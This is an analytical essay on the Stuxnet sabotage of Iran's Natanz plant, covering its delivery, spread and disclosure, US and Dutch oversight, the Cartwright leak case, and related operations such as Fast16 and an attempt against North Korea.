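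### What the Dutch reporting adds

In 2019 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* published an account of how the malware first got into the plant. According to the NL Times article *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program*, the American and Israeli services asked the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, in 2004 to help them gain access to Natanz. The AIVD set up two front companies with Iranian employees and fake business histories. The first failed because the Iranians were suspicious of it. An Iranian engineer recruited by the AIVD used the second to enter the plant several times as a technician. He collected information that the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the malware, and around September 2007 he carried it in on a memory stick.

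Four intelligence sources confirmed the Dutch role to the newspaper. The 2007 date fits the copy of version 0.5 that someone submitted to a scanning service that November. That version could spread only through project files, which is consistent with a human courier. But the claim that the malware broke centrifuges in 2007 and set Iran back for years goes well beyond the inspection record. The 2004 request also came before the proposal that Sanger's informants say Bush heard in 2006. Both accounts could be true if the services first wanted access for spying and settled on sabotage later.

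The Dutch newspaper also reported that the later versions began spreading from five Iranian suppliers. This matches the infection records but may add little to them, because Kaspersky Lab had published the same finding five years earlier and the newspaper could have relied on it.

The evidence clearly favours a release at the suppliers. It does not rule out that a contractor also carried a copy back out of Natanz, because analysts traced only 12,000 infections, about an eighth of the number Symantec had counted by September 2010. But the worm was already spreading among Iranian companies and could reach the rest of the world from there. The officials may have believed what they told Obama, since they met him months before Symantec had enough copies to reconstruct the routes. By the time Sanger published, though, Symantec's findings had been public for more than a year.

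### A design that spread

In an article quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), Langner estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost was spent on hiding the sabotage, most of it for the valve attack. The later versions put that secrecy at risk. The first, from June 2009, relied on memory sticks that start a program automatically. Symantec's Kevin Hogan said in iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* that it was not viral enough. The March 2010 version instead used the shortcut flaw to infect a computer as soon as someone viewed the stick's contents. That version accounts for 69 percent of the infections that Symantec traced.

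Luck also affected how far Stuxnet spread. The April 2010 version was almost identical to the March version, and the attackers also released it at Behpajooh, but it hardly spread. Symantec suggested that the March version might have started in a department with weaker security, but warned that the small number of recovered copies could distort the comparison. Kaspersky Lab attributed the difference to the steelmaker.

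It is uncertain whether Stuxnet's global spread led to its discovery. Grooten says it did, while Constantine thought the spread irrelevant because VirusBlokAda found the worm at a customer in Iran, whom Ulasen did not name. But Constantine overlooked how the worm was noticed there. It had infected many computers on one network, and Ulasen became suspicious because even freshly installed machines were crashing. Version 0.5 would have been unlikely to cause such an outbreak. If a programming fault exposed Stuxnet, it was more likely the one behind the crashes than the one the officials described.

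### How long each disclosure took

Security companies, officials and investigative reporters each supplied information that the others could not. The delays in the table run from September 2007, when the Dutch engineer reportedly carried the malware into Natanz. Counting from the first damage, which officials date to 2008, would shorten each delay by between a few months and just over a year.

| Channel | What became public | Delay | What the public still lacked |
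|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies | The malware, June 2010 | 2 years 9 months | Its purpose, target and authors |
| Security companies | Iran's nuclear programme as the target, September 2010 | 3 years | The authors, and proof of damage |
| Security companies | Version 0.5 and the valve attack, February 2013 | 5 years 5 months | Whether the valve attack had worked |
| Officials | A covert programme against Iran's computer systems, January 2009 | 1 year 4 months | The method and any sign of results |
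| Officials | The code name and the presidents' decisions, June 2012 | 4 years 9 months | Documents, the legal reasoning and a reliable account of the escape |
| Investigative reporters | The Dutch engineer, 2019 | About 12 years | His identity, and the British and French contributions |

The channels overlap, since the *New York Times* articles depended on officials who were willing to talk and Zetter's book drew on interviews with researchers at Kaspersky Lab. But only the security companies produced evidence that outsiders could check, and only they worked without the consent of anyone in the operation.

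Officials gave the earliest hint, in January 2009, but the government got details removed. The fuller story appeared only two years after the malware became public. By then there was less to protect, and some of those involved had a reason to give their own version of events.

All of this came too late to affect the main decisions. By the time VirusBlokAda published its find, Bush had approved the operation, Obama had continued it, and the attackers had released every version that analysts have since recovered. Iran had already replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. The only known decision left was whether to continue, and Obama made it in secret while the laboratories were still working out what the worm did.

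No one could have counted on a discovery at all, either. Stuxnet's later versions, which spread by themselves, were discovered within a year of their first release, but version 0.5 sat unrecognised in a malware collection for more than five years. Fast16, malware from about 2005 that falsified engineering simulations, was not publicly analysed until 2026.

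## What official records show about oversight and punishment

The public learned of Stuxnet too late to influence the main decisions, so only people with a legal right to secret information could have checked the operation while it was running. In the United States, those people include certain members of Congress. In the Netherlands, whose intelligence service reportedly helped get the malware into Natanz, they are ministers, a small parliamentary committee and an independent oversight body. Both countries publish their rules for informing these people, but neither government has said whether it followed them in this case.

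### What US law requires

Under the National Security Act, a president may approve a covert action only if it supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. He must record this decision in a written finding that names the government agencies taking part and states whether anyone outside the government will play a significant role. In this case, that would have meant Israel. In an emergency the president can decide first and write the finding within 48 hours, but a finding cannot authorise something that has already happened.

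The president normally has to report a covert action to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee. If he tells nobody in advance, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

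These rules give Congress notice of an operation but no power to veto it. A member who objects can complain to the president in private or try to cut off the money, but cannot lawfully tell the public. A finding therefore mainly creates a document with the president's name on it and informs a few people who do not work for him.

The law exempts "traditional military activities" without defining them. When Congress wrote the rule in 1991, its negotiators explained that they meant operations under a military commander, connected with current or expected hostilities, in which the overall American role would be apparent or acknowledged. Olympic Games fits this description poorly, because the United States was not at war with Iran and wanted to hide its role. But the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department and Cartwright was a serving general, so government lawyers could have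 considered treating some of the work as military.

| Route | Approval | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action, ordinary notice | Written presidential finding | Both intelligence committees, before the action starts |
| Covert action, limited notice | Written presidential finding | Eight congressional leaders, before the action starts |
| Military activity during the years of Olympic Games | President or defence secretary; no finding | General oversight by the armed services committees |
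| Secret military cyber operation since 2018 | President, or an official to whom he has delegated the power; no finding | Defence committees, within 48 hours after a sensitive operation, plus quarterly briefings |

### Which route Olympic Games took

No public document shows which of these routes the government used, but press reports suggest it used a finding. Officials told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had contributed its authority to run covert operations, which it can use only with a finding. Sanger's 2009 book described a finding from spring 2008. Seymour Hersh reported in the *New Yorker* in mid-2008 that Bush had signed a finding on Iran in late 2007, partly to undermine its nuclear ambitions, and that congressional leaders had agreed to fund the operations.

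The malware reportedly reached Natanz around September 2007, so a finding from spring 2008 could not lawfully have covered an attack that had already begun, and one from late 2007 might also have come too late. Bush may have signed an earlier finding that no reporter has described. He may also have relied on whatever approval covered the CIA's older sabotage of Iran's suppliers, or on military authority for part of the work.

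It is also unclear how much Congress knew. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June 2012 that it was disturbing to learn more from Sanger's new book than she had learned as chair. That suggests Congress was told little, if anything, but the book covers several secret programmes and her remark may not have been about Stuxnet. Any members who were briefed could not say so, and their silence therefore doesn't show whether they were told.

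### The response to the 2012 article

Congress reacted quickly to Sanger's article, but was mostly concerned that officials had talked to him. Senator John McCain accused the administration of leaking secrets to make Obama look strong in an election year, and called for a special counsel. Obama replied on 8 June that it was offensive to suggest that his White House had released classified information on purpose. The same day, Attorney General Eric Holder assigned two federal prosecutors to investigate recent leaks. One of them, Rod Rosenstein, took the Stuxnet case. In July a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on national security leaks and the law.

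Feinstein's committee approved a bill that summer that would have restricted which intelligence officials could speak to reporters. Senator Ron Wyden and news organisations objected, and Congress dropped most of the restrictions before passing the bill in December.

Congress made one change to the oversight of cyber operations. The defence act for 2013 required the Pentagon to brief the armed services committees every quarter on its offensive operations in cyberspace. The requirement gave more members regular information about military attacks, but it did not cover the CIA's covert actions or oblige anyone to review the Natanz operation.

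Concentrating on the leaks was practical because a senator could condemn an unauthorised disclosure without confirming that the story was true. To answer questions about who had approved the sabotage, the government would have had to admit that it had happened. Members who had been briefed years earlier and had not objected also had little to gain from reopening the decision.

### The Cartwright case

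The leak investigation led to James Cartwright, the general who had reportedly proposed the operation to Bush. FBI agents interviewed him on 2 November 2012, after he had retired. On 17 October 2016 he pleaded guilty in a federal court in Washington to one count of making false statements. He admitted falsely telling the agents that he had not given or confirmed classified information to Sanger. He had also denied discussing a particular country with Daniel Klaidman, a *Newsweek* reporter, although he had confirmed classified information about it in an email to Klaidman.

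Cartwright admitted misleading the FBI but said he was not the original source of the story. His lawyer said he had spoken to reporters to keep damaging details out of print. His account is plausible, since reporters often take such stories to officials before publication, and Sanger had interviewed many other participants. Prosecutors asked for a two-year prison sentence. Obama pardoned him on 17 January 2017, before the judge sentenced him and three days before leaving office.

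The operation's secrecy probably influenced the choice of charge. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2015 that the investigation had stalled, partly because a trial over the leak might force the government to confirm the joint operation with Israel. A false-statement charge avoided much of that problem, because prosecutors had to show only what Cartwright had told the agents and that it was untrue. His guilty plea then made a trial unnecessary. The conviction therefore established very little about Stuxnet, since nobody had to testify about who had approved it, what legal advice the government had received or what Congress had heard.

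### Directive 20

In October 2012, four months after Sanger's article, Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret set of rules for cyber operations. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, gave a copy to the *Guardian*, which published it in June 2013. The Justice Department charged Snowden that month over his leaks.

The directive distinguished between collecting intelligence from computers and producing "cyber effects", such as disrupting or destroying a computer system or the machinery it controls. An operation needed the president's specific approval if it was reasonably likely to have significant consequences. These included:

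- loss of life;
- significant damage to property;
- serious retaliation against the United States;
- serious harm to its foreign policy or economy.

Breaking centrifuges at Natanz would almost certainly have met this test. Officials from several departments also had to review proposed operations before they reached the president. They had to weigh risks including "the establishment of unwelcome norms of international behavior", a worry Sanger's informants attributed to Obama. The directive also ordered agencies to identify foreign targets against which offensive operations might be worth the risk, so it served to plan more such operations as well as to control them.

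Obama signed Directive 20 more than two years after the attackers compiled the last known version of Stuxnet, so it cannot show how he or Bush approved Olympic Games. It replaced a July 2004 Bush directive that would have applied during the campaign, but the government has not published that earlier directive. Directive 20's requirement for presidential approval matches Sanger's account of Obama personally authorising each step. The officials who wrote it may have been formalising an existing practice or fixing a problem that the campaign had exposed.

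The directive gave a vote only to reviewers who worked for the president. It would have required more departments to comment on an operation than appear in the accounts of the 2010 meeting, but a president who had already decided he had no better choice could still have approved the operation.

### Later rules

President Donald Trump replaced Directive 20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. His national security adviser, John Bolton, said the following month that the government's hands were no longer tied as they had been under Obama. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in a 2020 speech that the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. An attack that once needed a White House decision could thus go ahead within limits the president had already set.

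Congress changed the law in the same month, when the defence act for 2019 classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, even if the government intends never to acknowledge them. This removed the main obstacle to treating an operation like Stuxnet as military. If the armed forces carried out such an attack today on the orders of the president or defence secretary, they would need no finding and would not have to notify the eight leaders. An act from December 2017 does require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about a sensitive cyber operation, but only afterwards, within 48 hours.

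The CIA still needs a finding, but one finding can cover many operations. Yahoo News reported in July 2020 that Trump had signed one in 2018 allowing the agency to choose and carry out cyber operations against countries including Iran without White House approval for each. If the report is accurate, the congressional committees could have received proper notice of the finding and still known little about the individual attacks.

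President Joe Biden's administration revised Memorandum 13 in 2022. According to press reports, the revision gave the White House and the State Department more opportunity to review operations but left the Pentagon most of its delegated power. The government has not published either version in full, so outsiders cannot tell exactly who would have had to approve a similar operation in 2026. The published statutes are clearer, and they make it easier to attack a foreign plant without a presidential finding than it was in 2007.

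### The Dutch agent

The Dutch have argued more openly about whether their elected leaders knew. The argument began with *de Volkskrant*'s 2019 report on the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. According to NL Times, the Americans and Israelis turned to the Dutch partly because the AIVD had experience with nuclear intelligence. The service had long watched A. Q. Khan's network and had broken into an Iranian defence email system in 2000.

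On 8 January 2024, after a further two-year investigation by its reporter Huib Modderkolk, the newspaper reported that the man who carried in the malware was Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer, and not an Iranian one. Van Sabben did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The AIVD recruited him in 2005, according to *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage*, DutchNews.nl's English summary of the investigation. He died in a motorcycle crash near his home in Dubai about two years after the operation. Cyber Daily reports that the crash is not thought to have been suspicious, though some people in Dutch intelligence said he had "paid a high price".

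Modderkolk's investigation drew on 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment*. DutchNews.nl says that 19 of them worked for the AIVD or its military counterpart, the MIVD. That many intelligence sources for a secret operation makes some Dutch role likely. Van Sabben's role as the carrier is less certain, because the newspaper had given a different account of the carrier less than five years earlier.

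The method is also doubtful. According to Cyber Daily's summary, Van Sabben installed water pumps that carried an early version of Stuxnet. Version 0.5 spread only through Siemens project files, so a pump alone could hardly have infected the centrifuge controllers, although a laptop or memory stick brought in to set it up might have. Cyber Daily adds that the CIA and Mossad lost access to the plant when he died. This fits Langner's suggestion that the attackers lost their direct route before they released the self-spreading versions of 2009. But version 0.5 contained an instruction to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. If that date was already in the copy from November 2007, the attackers had planned to replace the version while Van Sabben was still alive.

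### Whether Dutch ministers knew

Summaries of the 2024 investigation differ on what the Dutch government knew. DutchNews.nl reports that neither Jan Peter Balkenende's cabinet nor the parliamentary committee for the intelligence services was told that a Dutch national had spread the virus. Ministers could have approved help with an operation against Iran without knowing this. The trade publication Computable says *de Volkskrant* found it unclear whether Balkenende himself knew of the operation, and that he declined to comment.

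The American and Israeli request reportedly came in 2004 and the AIVD recruited Van Sabben in 2005, but the cabinet that DutchNews.nl describes took office in February 2007. An earlier minister could therefore have approved the recruitment, or the search for access to Natanz, without that cabinet hearing about the sabotage.

Wim Voermans, a professor of constitutional law, saw a serious failure of control in the events the newspaper described. In remarks reproduced by Leiden University (2024), he said that the mission could have put the Netherlands in direct conflict with Iran, and that the government should control the crucial aspects of such missions.

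In Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher in cybersecurity, thought it implausible that the services had acted on their own. If the AIVD did not fully understand the operation, he reasoned, it could not have told ministers about it. If its leaders did understand, it is "highly unlikely" that they had no contact with the responsible ministers. According to the official explanation of the law in force in 2007, it was evident that a minister would take part in such risky decisions, and the service also needed permission to deploy agents. He added that there was no evidence that the services had broken the law, and that it was not certain that the AIVD had taken an active part.

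His argument omits the middle case that *de Volkskrant* described. Joost Sneller, a member of parliament, quoted the newspaper as saying that the AIVD knew it was taking part in an operation to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, and he asked whether it had been unaware that the method would be a computer virus. A service that knew about the sabotage but not the virus could not have briefed ministers on Stuxnet, but it could have told them that it was helping to sabotage another country's nuclear plant. Wim Kuijken, a former top civil servant whom Sneller also cited, thought informing the minister was part of the AIVD's job, and said the prime minister should know too because of the possible geopolitical consequences.

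Scherpenisse also relied on how the system is supposed to work. More recent inspections by the CTIVD, the independent body that checks whether the Dutch services obey the law, show that practice can differ. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), describes a review of operations between 2019 and 2022 in which the services used journalists as agents. In several of these operations, the AIVD obtained permission only after the journalist's deployment had begun. The operations took place under a newer and stricter law than the one in force in 2007. This makes the existence of a permission rule weaker evidence that the service obtained permission, though it does not show that anyone bypassed a minister over Natanz.

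### What the Dutch government answered

Ministers had already refused to discuss the matter in 2019. In *Vragen van het lid Karabulut* (2019), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Foreign Minister Stef Blok gave no information on who had decided what, whether parliament had been told or whether the government had taken legal advice. He did say that the AIVD had checked Modderkolk's book before publication for state secrets and risks to individuals. He also said that Iran's foreign ministry had put questions to the Netherlands orally, and that the Dutch had replied that the reports were the journalist's responsibility.

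The 2024 article led to three more sets of questions, which Interior Minister Hugo de Jonge answered on 26 January. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller* (2024), he would neither confirm the AIVD's involvement nor say whether a minister had approved it. He said that the services had worked under ministerial responsibility in 2007, as they did in 2024. That makes a minister answerable for what the services do, but it does not show that a minister knew about it. On the prime minister, he said only that the responsible ministers decide whether to inform him.

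De Jonge gave a fuller answer when two members of parliament asked whether the services had legal power to sabotage critical systems in hostile countries. He replied, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Six Dijkstra en Palmen* (2024), that neither the law nor the cabinet uses the word "sabotage", but that the services may carry out "disruption", including by technical means. He cited an article of the 2017 intelligence act and its predecessor in the 2002 act, which applied at the time of the reported mission. He said disruption is meant to discourage or stop activities that threaten the interests the services protect. He did not say whether disruption would cover destroying machinery in another country.

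A third member asked for a timeline of Van Sabben's mission and asked whether anyone had investigated his death. De Jonge declined to answer either question in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2024). In all three sets of answers, he pointed to the CIVD, the parliamentary committee that is the proper channel for secret matters.

According to CIVD's *Annual report 2024* (2025), that committee had already requested a letter about the AIVD's alleged role and about what the committee itself had been told, and had discussed it with the interior and defence ministers at an extra closed meeting on 18 January. It then "saw no reason to ask further questions". Most of its members were party leaders. Two of the parties that had sent public questions, D66 and New Social Contract, each had a member. The Socialist Party, which had asked about the timeline and Van Sabben's death, had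 none.

The committee may have reached its decision because ministers showed that someone had been properly informed in 2007 or that the law had not required it, or because members thought little would come of pursuing a 17-year-old operation. The members are not allowed to say which. In April 2024 the committee endorsed the view that its confidentiality rule also covers what it has *not* been told. A former member who was never told about Natanz would therefore break the rule by saying so, which makes the newspaper's claim about the committee almost impossible to confirm openly.

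### Whether anyone investigated the sabotage

DutchNews.nl reported that several members of parliament wanted an investigation, and Sneller asked the government to request one from the CTIVD. De Jonge replied that the oversight body chooses its own subjects and that he knew of no plan to examine this case. Parliament can also ask the CTIVD directly, and the CTIVD says it usually agrees. In late 2023, parliament's CIVD committee had made such a request about the AIVD's treatment of another man. The CTIVD took the case, but its findings were to go only to the committee because they were secret. None of the in-depth or exploratory investigations that the CTIVD describes for 2024 concerns Stuxnet or Van Sabben.

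An inquiry could also have had no consequences. In December 2023 the CTIVD told the heads of both services that some of their cooperation with private companies was unlawful because it lacked a sufficient legal basis, and in April 2024 it told their ministers the same. The service heads and the ministers rejected that judgment, so in February 2025 the CTIVD took the dispute to parliament.

No public inquiry into the sabotage itself has come to light in the United States either. The 2012 hearings were about leaks. In July 2025, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on Stuxnet, but it dealt with how to protect American infrastructure from similar attacks and did not investigate who had authorised Stuxnet. Agencies in either country may have reviewed their own operations without announcing it.

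The only known conviction connected with the operation is Cartwright's, for lying about his conversations with reporters. Iran's intelligence minister announced the arrest of several "nuclear spies" in October 2010, soon after Stuxnet became world news. He did not name them, and their connection to the malware is unclear. No American, Israeli or Dutch official is known to have faced charges for damaging the centrifuges or releasing code that infected computers around the world.

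## What other sabotage cases add

Outsiders could study Stuxnet because it spread to computers its developers did not control. That makes it an unusual and perhaps misleading case of covert sabotage. Fast16, another sabotage program from the same years, was built to stay inside the networks it attacked, and nobody explained it publicly until April 2026.

### How Fast16 falsified calculations

The malware Fast16 changed the results of engineering simulations while they were running. Engineers use such simulations to try out designs that would be expensive or dangerous to test physically. Two commercial simulation programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, can model car crashes, material strength and explosions. The first public analysis of Fast16 was *fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne.

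Fast16's main component was a driver, a program that Windows loads at startup and gives wide access to the computer. It placed itself between the disk and the programs stored there. When someone opened a program, Fast16 looked for traces of a particular Intel compiler and compared the code with 101 patterns. If it found a match, it changed the copy in memory but not the file on the disk, so an engineer who examined that file on a clean machine would have found nothing wrong.

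In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and AUTODYN and tied it to nuclear weapons research. The altered code acted only when the user was simulating a full-scale detonation with one of a few mathematical models meant for high explosives. Once the simulated material reached a condition that Symantec associates with the core of a nuclear weapon, the code began lowering some of the results. Zetter, who interviewed the researchers, explains that engineers would have thought their design had failed when the true results might have shown it working. A car-crash simulation on the same computer would have come out correctly, so testing the software on an ordinary problem would not have revealed the fault.

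SentinelLABS described the errors as small but systematic. Symantec was less sure that they would have gone unnoticed, because Fast16 changed some values but not others that depended on them, and an expert might have spotted the inconsistency. David Albright, the physicist who had analysed the losses at Natanz, told Zetter that engineers would have noticed the bad results but would probably have blamed their own mathematics or design. If so, Fast16 could have worked even if engineers noticed the errors, as long as the errors looked like something other than sabotage, as Stuxnet's effects did.

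An engineer who doubted a result could rerun the calculation on another computer. To make that computer give the same wrong answer, the attackers designed Fast16 to copy itself to other Windows machines on the same network, through shared folders with weak or default passwords. They limited its spread by having it copy itself only to local network addresses and not install itself on a computer that had any of 18 security products. The later versions of Stuxnet, by contrast, spread between organisations on memory sticks.

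Symantec found code targeting up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. The engineers may have suspected the software and gone back to an earlier release, so the attackers had to target that too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If this interpretation is right, the attackers kept receiving information from inside the target organisation. Slayton thinks this kind of intelligence made Stuxnet so expensive.

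### Which program came first

SentinelLABS wrote that Fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years. Symantec put the gap at about two years, and Zetter argues that the two programs were contemporaries. They hardly disagree about the evidence, but they date Stuxnet by different events. Fast16's components have compile times between June and August 2005. SentinelLABS counts from then to 2010, when VirusBlokAda discovered Stuxnet, and Symantec counts to 2007, when someone reportedly carried it into Natanz. Zetter looks at Stuxnet's development. The attackers registered its internet addresses in November 2005 and, by her account, tested it in early 2006.

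Zetter's comparison is the fairest because it compares Fast16's development with Stuxnet's. Nobody knows when the attackers first released Fast16, so its first use cannot be compared with Stuxnet's. The claim by SentinelLABS that Fast16 was the first operation of its kind is also uncertain, since a malware collection could still contain an earlier one that nobody has recognised.

Sanger's informants described Bush hearing a novel proposal in 2006, after years of sabotage with faulty parts and rigged power supplies. If an American or allied agency had already built Fast16 by then, software sabotage was less of a leap than they implied. Fast16 only falsified numbers, so it would not contradict Hayden's claim that Stuxnet was the first major cyberattack to destroy equipment.

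### Who made it, and against whom

The main clue to who wrote Fast16 comes from hacking tools stolen from the NSA, which an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. One file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on whether to treat them as friendly or to withdraw. The entry for Fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS connected this entry to the malware through the driver's name, which the developers had left inside another component.

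Zetter takes the entry as a sign that the NSA or an ally created Fast16. The relaxed wording makes that a reasonable inference, but the list also covered other countries' malware, so the entry proves only that the NSA knew about the driver. SentinelLABS found a further hint in old-fashioned labels in the code, which suggested programmers trained on the Unix systems common in government and military work, though many programmers outside government had the same training. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026), an independent analysis from the same month, called state authorship only plausible.

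The case for Iran as the target is also circumstantial. Albright pointed to the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, but said he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. He added that academic publications show that both simulation programs were used in Iran at the time. No one has reported finding Fast16 on an Iranian computer.

It is also unclear what Iran was simulating in 2005. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed that it had started again in 2005. Albright thinks the work continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations and no physical tests. If so, simulations would have been one of the few parts of the programme left to sabotage. If the American assessment was right, Fast16 may have had little to falsify in Iran, although its developers could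 have built it while they still thought the programme was active.

There is also no record of what Fast16 achieved. Nobody outside the target organisation counted failed simulations the way inspectors counted centrifuges at Natanz. Judging from what the code could do, Symantec thought the malware would probably have delayed a weapon, and Albright thought it could have wasted time and damaged morale.

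### Two decades without an explanation

Someone uploaded a copy of Fast16 to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in October 2017. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019 and tried for years to work out its purpose. He and Vitaly Kamluk explained it in April 2026, more than 20 years after its developers compiled it. Even then, only one VirusTotal scanning engine flagged the carrier program as malicious, and with limited confidence.

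They solved it with help from AI models. Working alone, the models mistook Fast16 for a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence, as did most human analysts at first. The models were far more useful as assistants. They reduced three weeks of dedicated work by Kamluk to 8 to 10 hours, and made it feasible for a less experienced analyst. These figures come from a July 2026 SentinelLABS study, which is reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*.

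For that study, the researchers turned the investigation into an eight-stage test for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in all three runs, though human operators had to intervene at important points. In one run, the model suggested that Fast16 might be a general compatibility tool because its patterns also matched two unrelated engineering programs. It withdrew the idea after checking whether the matches produced a coherent set of changes. SentinelLABS had itself listed those two programs as possible targets in April, but the July study rejected them. Interpretations of Fast16 from the first months after it became widely known may therefore need further correction.

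Easier analysis could reveal more old sabotage, but only if a copy of the malware survives and someone has shared it. A saboteur can prevent such analysis by removing the malware when the job is done.

Fast16 also shows why nobody can calculate how often covert sabotage gets exposed. A list of known cases includes only operations that have been exposed, so until April 2026 a historian of cyber sabotage would have had no reason to include Fast16. There may be many more undiscovered programs, or very few, since building them takes rare skills. Either way, known cases overstate the risk of exposure.

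The bias is probably larger when attackers are more careful. Stuxnet was discovered after it had spread through Iranian industry and a customer's computers had begun to crash. Fast16 stayed on the local network, avoided machines with security software and caused no damage that required replacing equipment. Stuxnet went undiscovered for roughly three years after it reportedly reached Natanz, and a government planning sabotage could reasonably hope to stay hidden longer. If its attack stayed hidden as long as Fast16 did, the officials who approved it would probably have retired before anyone could question them.

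### The failed attempt against North Korea

Known cases also overstate how often sabotage succeeds, because a failed attack may leave nothing to find. One reported failure became public only because former officials talked. According to *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015), a Reuters report in The Star, the NSA led an attempt to use a relative of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear weapons programme at about the same time as the attack on Iran. One American intelligence source said the developers had written a version that would activate on computers with Korean-language settings. A former senior official briefed on the operation said the agents could not reach the machines that ran the weapons programme.

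The third source had heard of the failure but did not know the details, so the account comes mainly from two unnamed people. Some technical evidence supports it. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky Lab said software carrying one of Stuxnet's stolen digital signatures had infected a computer in North Korea in March or April 2010. The sample had come from an address in China, and he relied on contacts for its origin. The software may have been only a spying tool, since no one has reported finding Stuxnet itself in North Korea.

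The officials blamed North Korea's secrecy and isolation, which left the attackers without a way to deliver a weapon that had apparently worked elsewhere. Iranian companies used the internet and did business abroad, and the later versions of Stuxnet took advantage of this by starting from five firms outside Natanz. North Korea had one main internet connection, through China, and people needed police permission to own a computer. Albright thought the Americans had probably tried to go through technology suppliers in Iran, Pakistan or China.

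The NSA would probably have had to make more than minor changes to Stuxnet to use it against North Korea. Experts told Reuters that few changes would be needed, because Iran and North Korea both used the P-2 centrifuge and probably Siemens control software. But Natanz ran mainly on the older IR-1, and the known versions of Stuxnet relied on detailed knowledge of that plant. An attack on a North Korean plant would have needed equally detailed knowledge, and American intelligence knew much less about North Korea than about Iran.

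Even a successful attack might have achieved little. Former officials and inspectors thought that North Korea had at least one more nuclear facility besides the known complex at Yongbyon. The country also probably had plutonium, which can be used in bombs and is made without centrifuges. Natanz was a good target partly because so much of Iran's enrichment took place in one known plant.

### Iran's cyber forces and their attacks

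Obama had worried about setting an example, and Iran was the country most likely to follow it. Iran became a more active attacker after 2010, but it had started earlier. Anderson and Sadjadpour (2018), in *Iran's Cyber Threat*, found little evidence of hacking aligned with the Iranian state before 2007. State-aligned hackers began to develop tools and run campaigns that year, three years before Stuxnet was discovered. FDD (2022), an advocacy think tank in Washington, traces Iran's cyber capabilities to the mass protests after the 2009 presidential election, when demonstrators organised online. Most victims of Iranian hacking were Iranians at home or abroad, according to Anderson and Sadjadpour.

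Domestic repression can therefore explain why Iran built these forces. Anderson and Sadjadpour think foreign attacks gave Iran a further motive to improve its defences and acquire a credible means of retaliation. To judge how much Stuxnet contributed, one has to look at the individual attacks.

In August 2012, malware called Shamoon destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, a secret NSA briefing from April 2013 prepared for talks with Britain's signals intelligence agency, attributed the attack to Iran and compared it with one on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012. The briefing is the best available document on the attack, and it suggests a more immediate cause than Stuxnet, which writers often say Shamoon avenged. The NSA concluded that Iran had shown a "clear ability to learn from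 the capabilities and actions of others". The Intercept (2015), which obtained the briefing from Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA feared Western attacks had helped Iran to improve.

The document supports that fear, but the lesson it describes is how to wipe an oil company's computers. It does not mention Stuxnet or suggest that Iran had learned to sabotage machinery through industrial controllers. The Cipher Brief's *Tehran's Path into Cyber Warfare* adds that the United States had imposed new sanctions on Iran's oil and financial sectors in November 2011. An attack on a rival's oil company looks more like a response to those events than to the damage to centrifuges two years earlier.

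The attacks on American banks have a stronger connection to the nuclear dispute. The attackers flooded the banks' websites with traffic so that customers could not reach them. The NSA briefing cited intercepted communications indicating that the attacks were retaliation for "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. Those activities could include Stuxnet, but also other sabotage and the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, for which Iran blamed Israel and the United States.

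In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for two companies allegedly sponsored by the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* lists 46 targeted companies, attacks on more than 176 days and costs of tens of millions of dollars. Those costs are of the same order of magnitude as Slayton's estimate of what Stuxnet cost Iran, though both figures are rough. No court has tested the allegations, and the announcement gives no motive.

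According to the prosecutors, the attacks began around December 2011, before Sanger's article of June 2012, and became almost weekly in September 2012, three months after it. The NSA dated the whole series from August 2012. The escalation is consistent with Hayden's warning about taunting the Iranians, but it also followed the attack on Iran's oil industry and the new sanctions. We can't tell from the timing whether the article, the attack or the sanctions mattered most.

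Prosecutors also charged one of the seven with breaking into the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York, in August and September 2013. He could read the dam's water levels, and could have opened or closed its gate if workers had not disconnected the gate for maintenance. Of these incidents, this one is closest to Stuxnet in method, but prosecutors did not accuse him of trying to move the gate.

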